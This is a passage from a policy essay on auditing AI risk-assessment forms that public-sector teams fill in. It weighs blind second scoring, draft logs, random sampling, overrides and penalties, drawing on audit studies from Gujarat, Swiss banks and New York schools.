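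A log of drafts would show when an answer changed after the screen displayed an unwelcome level. It might flag all five forms whose assessors deliberately lowered a rating, along with 15 honest corrections. Checking all 20 at half a day each would take ten days. The European bank's log revealed so much partly because loan officers didn't know about it. Assessors who knew about a log would work out the score on a private spreadsheet and enter only their final answers. Hiding the level until the team files its form would remove some of the temptation, but anyone can still calculate it when the weights are public.

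The blind second score is the closest of the eight to a tested reform. In the Gujarat trial, the colleges took their own readings instead of approving the auditor's, and a second assessor should likewise work from the evidence without seeing the first set of answers. Rescoring 20 files at five days each would take 100 days. About four of the files should contain a wrong level, and an assessor who spots three-quarters of these would find three.

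The Swiss banks' experience suggests that documents alone may not be enough for this. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside assessors also interview the people who build, run, use or are affected by a system. They tried their method on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were encouraging, but two cases can't show how well the method would work if a team tried to mislead the interviewer.

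Honest assessors often disagree, so the government should check whether a team's answers differ from a second assessor's mostly in one direction. Suppose the two disagree on six answers. If the team's answers are lower on three and higher on three, the differences are probably noise. Honest errors would make the team lower on all six only about 1.6% of the time, provided that errors in either direction are equally likely. Gujarat's bonus formula similarly averaged an auditor's differences from the colleges over several pollutants.

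Deterrence is harder to achieve. A false answer would have a 20% chance of being selected for audit and, if selected, a 75% chance of being detected, or 15% overall. If a lower level saves the team 30 days of work, then under the earlier audit model the penalty has to be equivalent to more than 200 days of work to outweigh the gain. Few public servants face a penalty that large for a doubtful risk rating. A more realistic penalty might be a full review of every form the team files for the next two years.

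Recorded overrides would give the two assessors who think the form is too harsh an honest way to say so. If ten teams a year use them and each override takes a day, they will take little time overall. But an override must be almost as easy as changing an answer, or assessors will change the answers instead, as the experienced Swiss loan officers did.

If people with no stake in the outcome set the weights, officials could not change the points to suit themselves, as US immigration authorities did, but this would not correct any of the 20 forms. Canada already comes fairly close, since the Treasury Board Secretariat sets the weights and other departments fill in most of the forms. AI developers, by contrast, set their own thresholds.

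If each team needs ten days to complete the form, 100 forms take 1,000 days. The first three changes together would add 37% to that, and the random sample would add 10%. A government that could make only one change should probably start with the sample, because it would replace the invented numbers with real ones and show which of the other changes were worth making. The sampling would need to continue for several years, because if only five of the 100 forms were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all five about a third of the time.

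### Burden, capture and new ways to cheat

Teams that already find the form slow will object to any of these measures. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They could at least estimate the value of cleaner water. Putting a price on preventing a wrongful visa refusal would be much harder, so the budget for checking AI forms will depend more on political judgement.

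A government could pay for some of the checks by shortening the form. A form with 30 answers that might be checked may be more useful than one with 65 that nobody checks. Niehaus and others (2013), cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that when corrupt officials run an anti-poverty programme, adding indicators of poverty can make the programme worse at reaching the poor, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

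The checkers can also lose their independence. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if the trial had lasted longer than two years. Higher pay does not solve this by itself. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages in Buenos Aires hospitals reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

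In AI, the small number of qualified assessors is probably a bigger danger than bribery. An outside expert may hope to work for the developer one day, or need its permission to see the next model. Random assignment and central payment prevent a developer from picking the most lenient assessor, but they help less if every qualified person has the same incentives. If assessors rotated, a lenient report might at least be discovered.

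A stronger objection is that strict checks remove judgement that did some good. When New York teachers pushed a student's score over the pass mark, the student became about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma. The drop in advanced diplomas apparently occurred because some students moved on before they had learned the basics. Dee and colleagues also cite research from Romania, where cameras in exam rooms reduced cheating but also reduced the number of poor students who reached college.

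Even with accurate inputs, a scoring rule reproduces its designers' mistakes. In the child protection agency that Bosk studied, a reform that only stopped William from changing his answers would have put more parents on the registry for having been victims of violence. A government that tightens checks on inputs should therefore allow overrides at the same time.

People will also adapt to whatever the checkers look at. Gujarat's auditors visited by appointment, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment harder that day. An AI team could likewise assign extra staff to review decisions during the week of a test. Even adding a survey question can change later answers. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and others (2018) in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

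Surprise visits and random selection make this kind of preparation harder. How the checks are spread across files also matters. With the same number of checks, a second assessor could score all 65 answers in 20 of the 100 files, or 13 randomly chosen answers in every file. A single false answer has a 20% chance of being checked either way. If a form has three false answers, the chance that at least one is checked is 20% under the first method and 49% under the second. The second method also means every team can expect some of its answers to be checked, but it takes more work because the assessor has to become familiar with 100 systems instead of 20.
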